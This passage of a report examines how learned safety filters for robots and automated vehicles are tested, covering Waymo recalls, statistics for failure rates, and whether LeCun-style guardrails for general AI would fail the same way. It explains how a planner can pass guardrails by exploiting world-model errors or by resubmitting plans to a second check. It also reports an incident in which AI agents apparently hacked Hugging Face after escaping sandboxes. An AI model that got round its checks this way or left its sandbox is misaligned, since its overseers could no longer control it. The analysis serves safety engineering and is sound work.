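*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a monitor for robot arms that imitate human demonstrations. The monitor scores each proposed action by the lowest safety margin expected later in the task, and adjusts actions that score below zero. Ahmed and Begum compared it with a learned barrier function that detected unsafe states almost as well, but whose corrections worked only 6.9 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for the monitor. They had trained this barrier function only to tell safe states from unsafe ones, so over most of the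 unsafe region it gave almost no indication of which way to correct. The 6.9 per cent applies to this simplified version; others, such as that of Castañeda and colleagues, are also trained to satisfy the barrier condition.

Selective publication can also make new methods look more reliable than they are. Suppose 20 laboratories each build a filter that fails in 20 per cent of runs, and each tests it ten times. The chance of ten clean runs is 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, so about two laboratories will see no failures. If only those two publish, readers will conclude that such filters never fail.

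### Benchmarks that change the machine

A shared benchmark removes some of this freedom, because every method faces the same conditions. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2022) built *Safe-Control-Gym*, which simulates a quadrotor and a cart that balances a pole. The user picks a task and sets the constraints. The controller's equations can use nominal masses and lengths that differ from those of the simulated machine. The user can also disturb the motor commands and sensor readings, then repeat the same disturbances for the next controller. In their comparison, a controller that started from a rough physics model and learned the model's errors needed far less data than reinforcement learning without such a model.

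The benchmark was also the basis of a 2022 competition in which teams programmed a drone to fly through gates and around obstacles. At the easiest level, the teams knew all the conditions. The next level changed the drone's mass and inertia, and a harder one also moved the gates and obstacles. Adding changes in stages helps identify why a program fails, since one that passes the first level but fails the second probably depends on the drone's exact mass or inertia. Passing a level is evidence only that a program can handle changes within the range the organisers chose.

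### Searching for the crash

Random disturbances are an inefficient way to find rare failures. If one simulated run in a million ends in a crash, an engineer needs about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the crash directly. The engineer lists everything in the simulation that chance controls, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the error in each sensor reading, and gives each possible value a probability. A search program then picks the values at every time step while the vehicle's software reacts as usual. The program tries to maximise

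the sum of log p(disturbance) over all steps − a penalty if no failure occurs.

The penalty is larger the further the vehicle stayed from a failure, so the program gets useful feedback from near misses. If the penalty is large enough, the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a failure gets the best score.

For example, suppose the disturbances follow a bell curve and a crash requires sideways pushes that add up to four standard deviations over four steps. A single push of that size lowers the score by 4²/2 = 8, while four pushes of one standard deviation lower it by 4 × ½ = 2. The search ranks the four small pushes higher because they are e⁶, or about 400, times as likely. An engineer who tested only single large pushes would miss that more likely path to a crash.

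In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) tried the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The search found collisions. A version that used deep reinforcement learning needed less simulation than one that used tree search, and the collisions it found were more likely to occur.

Searching for failures produces examples but no failure rate, and a search that finds nothing may have been a poor one. For instance, the gameplay filter's training adversary missed weaknesses that a new adversary found. A search run in a simulator also can't find failures that the simulator leaves out. Ahmed and Begum trained their monitor in a simulated copy of the workspace, which they built from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They moved objects, added noise and steered the arm towards the edge of the safe set, and about 40 per cent of the 500 or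 so runs per task failed. The copy did not simulate contact forces, and it predicted success for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed on the real arm.

### Pushes and payloads

Physical tests include the contact forces, but testers still have to measure the disturbance. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the peak pull on their quadruped in each run, so we know the gameplay filter's failures occurred outside its training range. Without those measurements, we couldn't tell a shift from an ordinary fault.

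Engineers also need to check that changing the payload changes how the robot moves. A filter that passed a test with the gravel load on McKinnon and Schoellig's robot would have faced hardly any shift, even though the load sounds large.

### What 50 clean trials can establish

Ahmed and Begum report an unusually clear hardware result. A Franka arm had to pick a particular sweet out of a cluttered workspace in one task and transfer an object to a bowl in another. It succeeded in all 50 runs of each task with the monitor on, but in only 25 per cent of runs on the first task and 20 per cent on the second without it.

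If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 50, p is 5.8 per cent. A robot that failed that often would still complete 50 runs without a failure one time in 20. The table shows the same calculation for other results.

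| Failures observed | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| 1 of 50 | 9.1% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a filter has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and few laboratories can run that many on hardware for each version of a filter.

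The calculation assumes independent trials, but runs on the same afternoon share the lighting, the camera calibration and the state of the gripper. Suppose 50 runs took place in five sessions of ten, and the conditions in each session determined whether all ten runs succeeded or failed. The test then has only five independent trials, and the highest plausible failure rate after a perfect record is 45 per cent. Real sessions are rarely that uniform, but a perfect record doesn't show how strongly the runs depend on one another.

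Even with independent trials, the 5.8 per cent figure holds only for conditions like those tested. Ahmed and Begum moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees, and they warn that the monitor's predictions become unreliable beyond those limits. They show examples of such failures but give no count. If one job in ten fell outside the limits and the robot failed at half of those, its overall failure rate would be 5 per cent even if it never failed inside them. More trials inside the limits would not reveal those failures.

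Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, criticise reporting only a success rate. They ask researchers to state the number of runs, the starting conditions and the criteria for success, to analyse the results statistically, and to describe how the robot failed. For safety filters, the starting conditions matter most, because they determine which shifts the test covered.

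### Testing the alarms

No test can cover every condition, so engineers also rely on alarms that warn when a model's predictions no longer fit. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World* (Or, 2026) compared several alarms on recordings of a device pushing an object across a table. Each clip covered 3.2 seconds and contained only the pusher's positions and the positions it was commanded to move to. The comparison used 700 unaltered clips and 5,250 altered ones, for example with the motion delayed or some of the commands reversed. The score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen altered clip sets off a stronger alarm than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

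| Alarm based on | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Difference between predicted and recorded next position | 0.982 |
| The same difference, scaled by disagreement among five networks | 0.972 |
| The largest of three measures, including the scaled difference | 0.957 |
| Disagreement among the five networks alone | 0.828 |
| Unusual changes in position alone | 0.592 |

The alarm performed worse when it combined measures than when it used simple prediction error alone. This can happen because an extra measure can raise the scores of normal clips more than those of altered ones. One suggestion is to trigger the alarm with whichever measure works best and store the others for later diagnosis.

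The test favours the prediction error because every alteration changed either the motion or the commands but not both, creating exactly the mismatch this measure detects. The clips also overlap and come from a limited number of recordings, so they provide less independent evidence than the count of 5,250 suggests. The label "altered" does not mean that the motion would have been dangerous, and Or stresses that the absence of an alarm does not guarantee safety.

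Ahmed and Begum had even less success using disagreement between models. They trained five copies of their arm's controller from different starting weights, but disagreement among the copies scored only 0.525 at telling safe states from unsafe ones, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. The simulated car in the fast zone crashed for a similar reason.

An alarm's threshold also needs testing at the rate the robot will use it. If the threshold is set so that about 5 per cent of normal clips exceed it, a robot that checks one 3.2-second clip after another will have a false alarm about once a minute. That is too often if each false alarm stops the robot.

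### What companies must report on US roads

Research laboratories have no general duty to publish their failures, but companies with automated vehicles on US roads must report certain crashes to NHTSA under an order first issued in 2021. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, and the Department of Transportation still treated it as in force in a 2026 filing. The order covers fully automated systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed under human supervision.

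Companies now have five days to report more serious crashes, such as those with a death or a hospital visit, up from one day under the earlier order. They report less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. ASA's *federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) notes that some minor crashes no longer need a report. For fully automated vehicles, the threshold is $1,000 of property damage. In *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley considers the reporting duties significantly easier, although the order's basic structure has not changed.

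NHTSA acknowledges that companies sometimes misreported driver assistance as full automation and vice versa. A larger limitation is that the order covers only crashes. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA. But under the order, a company does not have to report a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its first investigation of that behaviour in October 2025 because of media reports.

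The duty to file recall reports is separate and applies whether or not anyone has crashed. NHTSA enforces at least part of this duty. When Waymo filed its flooded-road recall while still developing the remedy, NHTSA required an amended report that described the remedy.

### Waymo's school-bus repair

Three Waymo recalls show why a repair needs as much testing as the original software. They concern traffic rules and closed roads, not learned dynamics, and Waymo does not say a safety filter failed in any of them.

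Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car as blocking the school bus and make it move off. A change to one component had exposed a weakness in another. Waymo does not say whether the predictor was learned.

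Waymo's first known school-bus incident was on 22 September. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation", and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The company counted 12 citations and no collisions. It did not say how many school-bus encounters the validation included.

The NTSB is investigating two later incidents in Austin, Texas, on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after the correction was supposedly complete. The query will also examine what caused the incidents after the correction.

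The correction may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Cars with the fault drove for about eight school weeks before the correction was complete, and roughly 35 more school weeks passed before the query opened. At a constant weekly rate, about four fifths of the incidents would fall after the correction. If the share were 55 per cent, the weekly rate would have dropped by about 70 per cent. This calculation is rough, because NHTSA may have stopped counting before November and the amount of driving also changed. According to Bot Mutiny's incident blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), NHTSA has withheld the total number of incidents, so outsiders cannot do the calculation properly. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

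The later incidents show that the correction did not end the behaviour. Their cause could have been the original one or a different one, and replaying only the original incidents would not have detected a different cause.

### Closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

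The report NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in general terms. According to the amended version of 2 July, the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the new recall report, which describes a software update on 6 November meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes marked as closed by cones. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway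 trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries, and at the end of the month it still had no final remedy.

A few days without an incident would have been poor evidence that the 6 November update worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. At that rate, three days would pass without an incident about half the time even if the update did nothing. We would need two weeks without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving, to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. The wait would have to be longer still because the incidents came in clusters, with seven cars in one day in May and three in one day in November, and cars that run the same software and meet the same cones do not provide independent evidence.

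### What a useful failure report would contain

Waymo left the space for the cause blank in both the school-bus report and the June construction-zone report. It gave some explanation elsewhere, but not enough to trace how what the car detected led to what it did. Besides the prediction, the proposed action and the moment of intervention, an investigator needs the observed motion, the software version, which parts of the software were learned, and their training data. Storing several alarm measures, as Or suggests, would also let the investigator see which of them could have given a warning.

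A failure report should state how often the system faced the same situation without failing, as Cruise did for its left-turn crash. Waymo's 12 citations have no such figure. Research papers should give counts as well as percentages so that readers can check the percentages. Ahmed and Begum report 25.0 per cent success in 50 unmonitored runs, which would be 12.5 successes, so either the percentage or the number of runs must be wrong.

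When a filter is repaired, the useful details to report are the test conditions, the number of trials, the remaining failures and any new false alarms. A regulator could ask for the same details again after six months of use.

Such a report can be short. For the car on the slippery road in the first section, it would give the learned and actual friction, the speed and distance at which the filter braked, the predicted and achieved deceleration, and the impact speed. It would also give the number of wet-road stops the engineers tested before the crash and the number they tested after changing the filter.

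## What the robot record implies for guardrail costs in general AI, 2022–2026

In the 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, Yann LeCun proposes a design for general AI much like that of the robots with latent world models. The system, which he calls objective-driven AI, would learn to predict the results of its possible plans, and fixed rules called guardrails would rule out the harmful ones. The guardrails would depend on learned predictions, as the robots' filters did, so they could fail for the same reasons.

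### LeCun's design

The system has six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each should be differentiable, which lets the system calculate how a small change in an action would change the final cost.

In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, LeCun gives the steps. The perception module turns observations into a representation of the present state, s₀. The world model f̂ predicts the state that follows each action. The actor module then searches for the actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that

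minimise task(sₙ) + g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … + g(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = f̂(sₜ, aₜ).

The cost module computes a task cost, which measures the distance to the current goal and changes with each job, and a guardrail cost g, which never changes and applies to every predicted state. Of the last two modules, one stores past states and costs, and the other configures the rest for each task. As LeCun notes, this is model predictive control, the method that drove the AutoRally truck.

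If g is an ordinary cost, a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for hitting a person and 1 point for each minute of delay. The system would then hit a person to save two hours, even with perfect predictions. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are* quotes a LinkedIn post by LeCun saying that AI systems should pursue the goals people give them "subject to guardrails". This wording suggests hard constraints, which make the proposal stronger because no benefit can outweigh them.

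The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists LeCun's examples, which range from the very abstract (subservience to humans and empathy) to low-level rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife.

### The case for guardrails

Developers usually make language models safer by fine-tuning, or further training on examples of good and bad answers. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, LeCun objects that no set of examples can cover everything people might ask, and that a fine-tuned model can produce nonsense on a question outside its training. A guardrail applies to each plan at the moment of use, even in situations nobody anticipated, and a user's instructions cannot switch it off. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which LeCun calls for systems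 that, unlike language models, are safe "by design". According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun compares the problem to aircraft safety, which depends on careful engineering and regulation.

In the slides, the world model can also include a variable for whatever it cannot predict, such as which way a pedestrian will turn. The planner tries many values of that variable and can choose a plan that is acceptable in the worst case. For long tasks, LeCun proposes several world models at different levels of detail, with guardrails at each level.

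The robot record partly supports the case for imperfect guardrails. Most of the learned filters reduced failures compared with no filter, and the realistic alternative to an imperfect guardrail may be no check at all. LeCun cites automatic emergency braking as an example of learned perception that saves lives, crediting it with a 40 per cent reduction in frontal collisions in Europe. Automatic braking can fail on a slippery road, but few people would remove it for that reason.

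### What LeCun and AMI Labs have built

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris startup. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI Labs says on its website that its world models will let AI systems plan "subject to safety guardrails", and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among its target uses. In early June it had about a dozen staff and no product, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

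LeCun's published research since then has concentrated on the world model. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compressed representation of the next image instead of every pixel. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from New York University and AMI Labs that LeCun co-authored, uses such a model to plan simulated tasks like pushing a block to a target. The planner minimises only the predicted distance to the goal and has no guardrail term, so the results are evidence about prediction and planning but not about whether guardrails work.

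Encouraging evidence suggests that these models generalise. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared video encoders by using each to plan simulated robot-arm tasks. On a task left out of training, the two JEPA encoders kept about 90% of their usual success rate, while one rival encoder completed none of its attempts and another completed 5 of 40. With corrupted or partly hidden images, the best JEPA encoder completed 83 of 180 attempts, which was far more than the rivals' 1 and 12 but still less than half.

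*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one kind of JEPA can recover the variables that determine what happens, up to a linear transformation. The proof covers a broad class of worlds in which the rules of change stay the same over time and random noise is additive. A worn joint or a newly wet road breaks the assumption that the rules stay the same.

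### Proofs and filters for general AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter use of world models. A safety specification defines what the AI system must not cause, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets it. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, but it does not have to describe everything. Where feasible, it should also overestimate the range of possible effects, much as a robot's error bound does.

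The guarantee holds "with respect to the world model", so it can rule out mistakes in the planner's reasoning but not the omission of a real effect from the model, such as the fan in the Berkeley drone's case. To address this, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an AI system refine its model and the verifiable version of it together as it operates, so that it can detect and correct departures from the specification. The paper sets out a research programme and cites earlier work on individual parts, such as learning world models with a measured error.

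*Human-AI Safety* argues for applying robot-style safety filters to generative AI. Control engineers know how to account for the feedback between a machine's actions and its surroundings, but have relied on hand-built descriptions of the state and rigid models of people. Generative AI offers much richer descriptions. A chatbot's filter might predict how a person would respond over the next several messages, then change a reply that was likely to lead to harm.

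Such a filter would depend heavily on its predictions about the person, as the filter in Hu's simulated road crossings did. A chatbot's filter would have to predict beliefs and moods, which are harder to measure than a pedestrian's position.

### How a correct rule can pass a harmful plan

A rule against running people over can fail even if it is written correctly and never changed, because the system applies it to predicted states. If the world model predicts that a person will step back but the person stays put, the predicted states contain no collision, so the system allows the plan. Zoox described a similar error in its recall report, an overconfident prediction that a car would keep moving.

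The rule also depends on a learned way to recognise a person in the predicted representation. An AdaJEPA experiment illustrates how this might go wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the model's predictions back into images. When the real block was red, a colour absent from training, the decoded image often showed a grey one. Blocks of unfamiliar shapes could appear as similar shapes from the training data. A guardrail against moving red blocks might therefore fail to trigger. However, the decoder was also trained on the original colours, so the representation may still have contained the red.

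Good average accuracy does not rule out such errors. Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey, that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *stable-worldmodel*, which presents a test platform, that events such as contact or a change in an object's physical properties may occur only under particular behaviour and so be missing from the data. A model can therefore score well on ordinary recordings while mispredicting the events that matter most to a guardrail.

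### Planning finds the model's mistakes

A planner compares many possible plans, and each comparison is another chance for a wrong prediction to make a harmful plan look safe. Suppose a robot must stay at least 50 cm from people, and 1,000 of its possible plans would really pass someone at 25 cm. The model's errors in predicting this distance follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm and are independent. A plan passes the guardrail if the error adds 25 cm or more, which happens 0.6 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is

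1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.8 per cent.

On average, six harmful plans pass, and the safest-looking one has a predicted distance of about 57 cm. The chance of any passing would stay below 1 per cent only if the model misjudged no more than about one harmful plan in 100,000.

Those six plans cause harm only if the planner chooses one of them. If there are also 9,000 safe plans, and harmful plans are no better for the task, it will choose a harmful one less than 0.1 per cent of the time. But harmful plans are often better for the task because they take a shortcut, such as moving close to a person instead of going round. If every harmful plan is better than every safe one, the planner will choose a harmful plan whenever one passes the filter. The danger depends on both the model's error rate and how often breaking the rule would help the system reach its goal.

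Real errors are rarely independent, because similar plans depend on similar predictions. If the 1,000 plans fell into 20 groups of 50 and the model judged every plan in a group alike, the chance that any would pass would fall to 11 per cent. But when the model did make a mistake, it would approve about 50 harmful plans at once, so trying a slightly different plan would offer no protection.

The 0.6 per cent figure is illustrative, but robotics researchers have seen planning and training favour a model's mistakes. Examples include the rollovers of AutoRally's simulated truck and the imagined escapes of Seo and colleagues' simulated car. These cases show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it would occur in a general AI system trained on far more data.

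A safety margin helps as long as the errors stay the same. If the guardrail requires a predicted distance of 70 cm, the chance that any of the 1,000 harmful plans passes falls to about 0.3 per cent. If the system then moves to a place where people walk differently, and the model overestimates every distance by 20 cm, the chance returns to 99.8 per cent. A verified bound protects better than a margin based on typical errors, because no harmful plan can pass as long as the true error stays within the bound, however many plans the planner tries.

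### How closely general AI resembles a robot

The analogy is closest for some of the uses AMI Labs has named. In a chemical plant, sensors can measure temperatures and pressures, engineers largely agree on what counts as a failure, and operators often have a shutdown procedure. A guardrail there would resemble a robot's safety filter, and engineers could test it in similar ways.

The robot cases offer little evidence about guardrails such as empathy, since most of their failures were easy to define. Engineers can measure whether a tower of blocks fell, but people disagree about whether an honest, painful answer was unkind. A guardrail for empathy would probably have to learn from human judgements, which might not apply in a new setting. A harmful plan could then pass because the guardrail rated its consequences wrongly, even if the world model predicted them perfectly.

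General AI may also need to predict much further ahead. Tearle and colleagues' race-car filter planned 0.75 seconds of driving, while the harm from a business decision might take months to appear. LeCun's own argument against language models applies here. The slides say that if each generated word has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n words is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step of a world model's prediction has a 1 per cent chance of a serious error, a 100-step prediction is sound only 37 per cent of the time. This assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, which is too pessimistic for both kinds of system. An objective-driven system can plan again after each action. It can also use a coarser model to plan in fewer steps, and at the same error rate a five-step plan would be sound 95 per cent of the time. But a coarse plan to take a taxi to the airport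 leaves out the pedestrian on the way, so the system can protect that person only by using the detailed model, and only once the taxi is near.

Stopping may not be a safe fallback either. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records could leave both the old and new systems unusable, much as the Cruise car that braked in a junction stayed in another car's path. For many digital tasks, engineers can arrange a better fallback, such as restoring an earlier copy, but that doesn't help once a password has leaked or someone has read a message.

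Some differences favour general AI. The block-plucking and Jenga robots learned from at most a few thousand recordings, while *VJEPA* (2026) describes models that first learn from internet video and then need only limited training to predict the effects of actions. The broader data should make more situations familiar. But the videos mostly show how people respond to other people, and people may respond differently to a new kind of AI system, as the pedestrians did in the delivery-robot example.

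General AI's larger advantage over robots is probably that there is more time to check its actions. A drone filter may have a hundredth of a second to judge an action, whereas an AI system that drafts a contract can wait a day for a lawyer to review it. A system that writes a program can run it on test data first. This advantage shrinks if the operator wants immediate answers or the system produces more plans than people can review.

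### Which repairs carry over

Online validation carries over from robots to other AI systems when results appear quickly. An AI system that controls a furnace can compare the predicted temperature with the measured one every second and switch to a simpler controller if they differ. A system that changes a patient's treatment may wait weeks for the result and make many more decisions in the meantime. When outcomes are slow to appear, engineers would need early signs that reliably predict harm, and would have to check those signs for distribution shift too.

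Avoiding unfamiliar plans conflicts with part of LeCun's vision. In the interview, he says AI systems should predict how reliable their own predictions are. When they are uncertain about an action, they should try it, observe the result and correct the model, much as infants learn about gravity by dropping toys. A safety filter with an uncertainty limit blocks those actions. A system could do both by experimenting only where mistakes are harmless, such as in a simulation, and keeping to familiar plans elsewhere. Too strict a limit made the simulated hopper stand still to stay close to its data, and it would similarly remove much of the benefit of general AI.

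Both uses require the model to estimate its uncertainty. According to *VJEPA*, existing JEPA world models that plan with actions make a single prediction with no uncertainty estimate, and the paper proposes a version that predicts a range of outcomes. That range can still be too narrow. Several networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, as they did when the simulated car entered the fast zone.

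Adaptation has direct evidence from LeCun's own line of research. After each short series of actions, AdaJEPA compares the predicted and observed results and adjusts the last layers of its encoder and predictor. This nearly doubled the success rate with blocks of unfamiliar shapes. The gains were modest when the moving block or the fixed target turned red, probably because the model used colour to tell them apart. AdaJEPA returns to its original model at the start of each task. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) makes the training persistent and reports larger gains:

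| Best planning score | Fixed model | AdaJEPA | JEPA-TTT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions rotated | 0.080 | 0.121 | 0.490 |
| Contact rotated | 0.127 | 0.186 | 0.619 |
| Wave-like disturbance in a two-room task | 0.557 | 0.579 | 0.799 |
| Average over all the shifts tested | 0.267 | 0.297 | 0.678 |

These scores measure progress on the task and don't measure how many harmful actions a system would take while it adapted. Persistent updates can also preserve a mistake, a risk Yu describes for world models generally.

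Adapting the encoder can also make a fixed guardrail fail. Suppose the guardrail treats any state whose first number exceeds 1 as "person too close", and a dangerous scene produces 1.1. If an encoder update lowers that number to 0.9, the guardrail misses the danger even though its rule hasn't changed. AdaJEPA's updates are small, so this may happen rarely, but Wang and colleagues tested it without a guardrail and so could not have observed the problem. Engineers could give the guardrail its own frozen encoder, which would not benefit from adaptation, or retest the guardrail on known dangerous scenes after every update.

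A separate check can protect against the planner's search if it does not share the first model's mistakes. Suppose the check is a second model that also misjudges 0.6 per cent of harmful plans, independently of the first. If the planner submits a single harmful plan, the second model passes it 0.6 per cent of the time. If the planner can keep submitting plans until one passes, it has about six that the first model misjudged, and the chance that the second model passes at least one rises to about 3.5 per cent. If the second model also misjudges one in ten of the plans that the first misjudged, that chance is 47 per cent. Two models trained on the same videos could easily share that many mistakes. A refusal should therefore lead to a backup or a human review, not to unlimited further attempts.

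Limits that need no prediction avoid this problem. The energy limit on Römer and colleagues' robot arm depends on the arm's mass and speed, not on its planner's predictions. Similar limits for a software agent could include capping its spending or running it on a computer with no internet connection. LeCun agrees that such barriers matter. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls recent incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, "totally preventable". He blames badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that were supposed to contain the agents. An objective-driven system would also need a secure sandbox, because its guardrails could allow a plan to leave it if the world model predicted that leaving was harmless.
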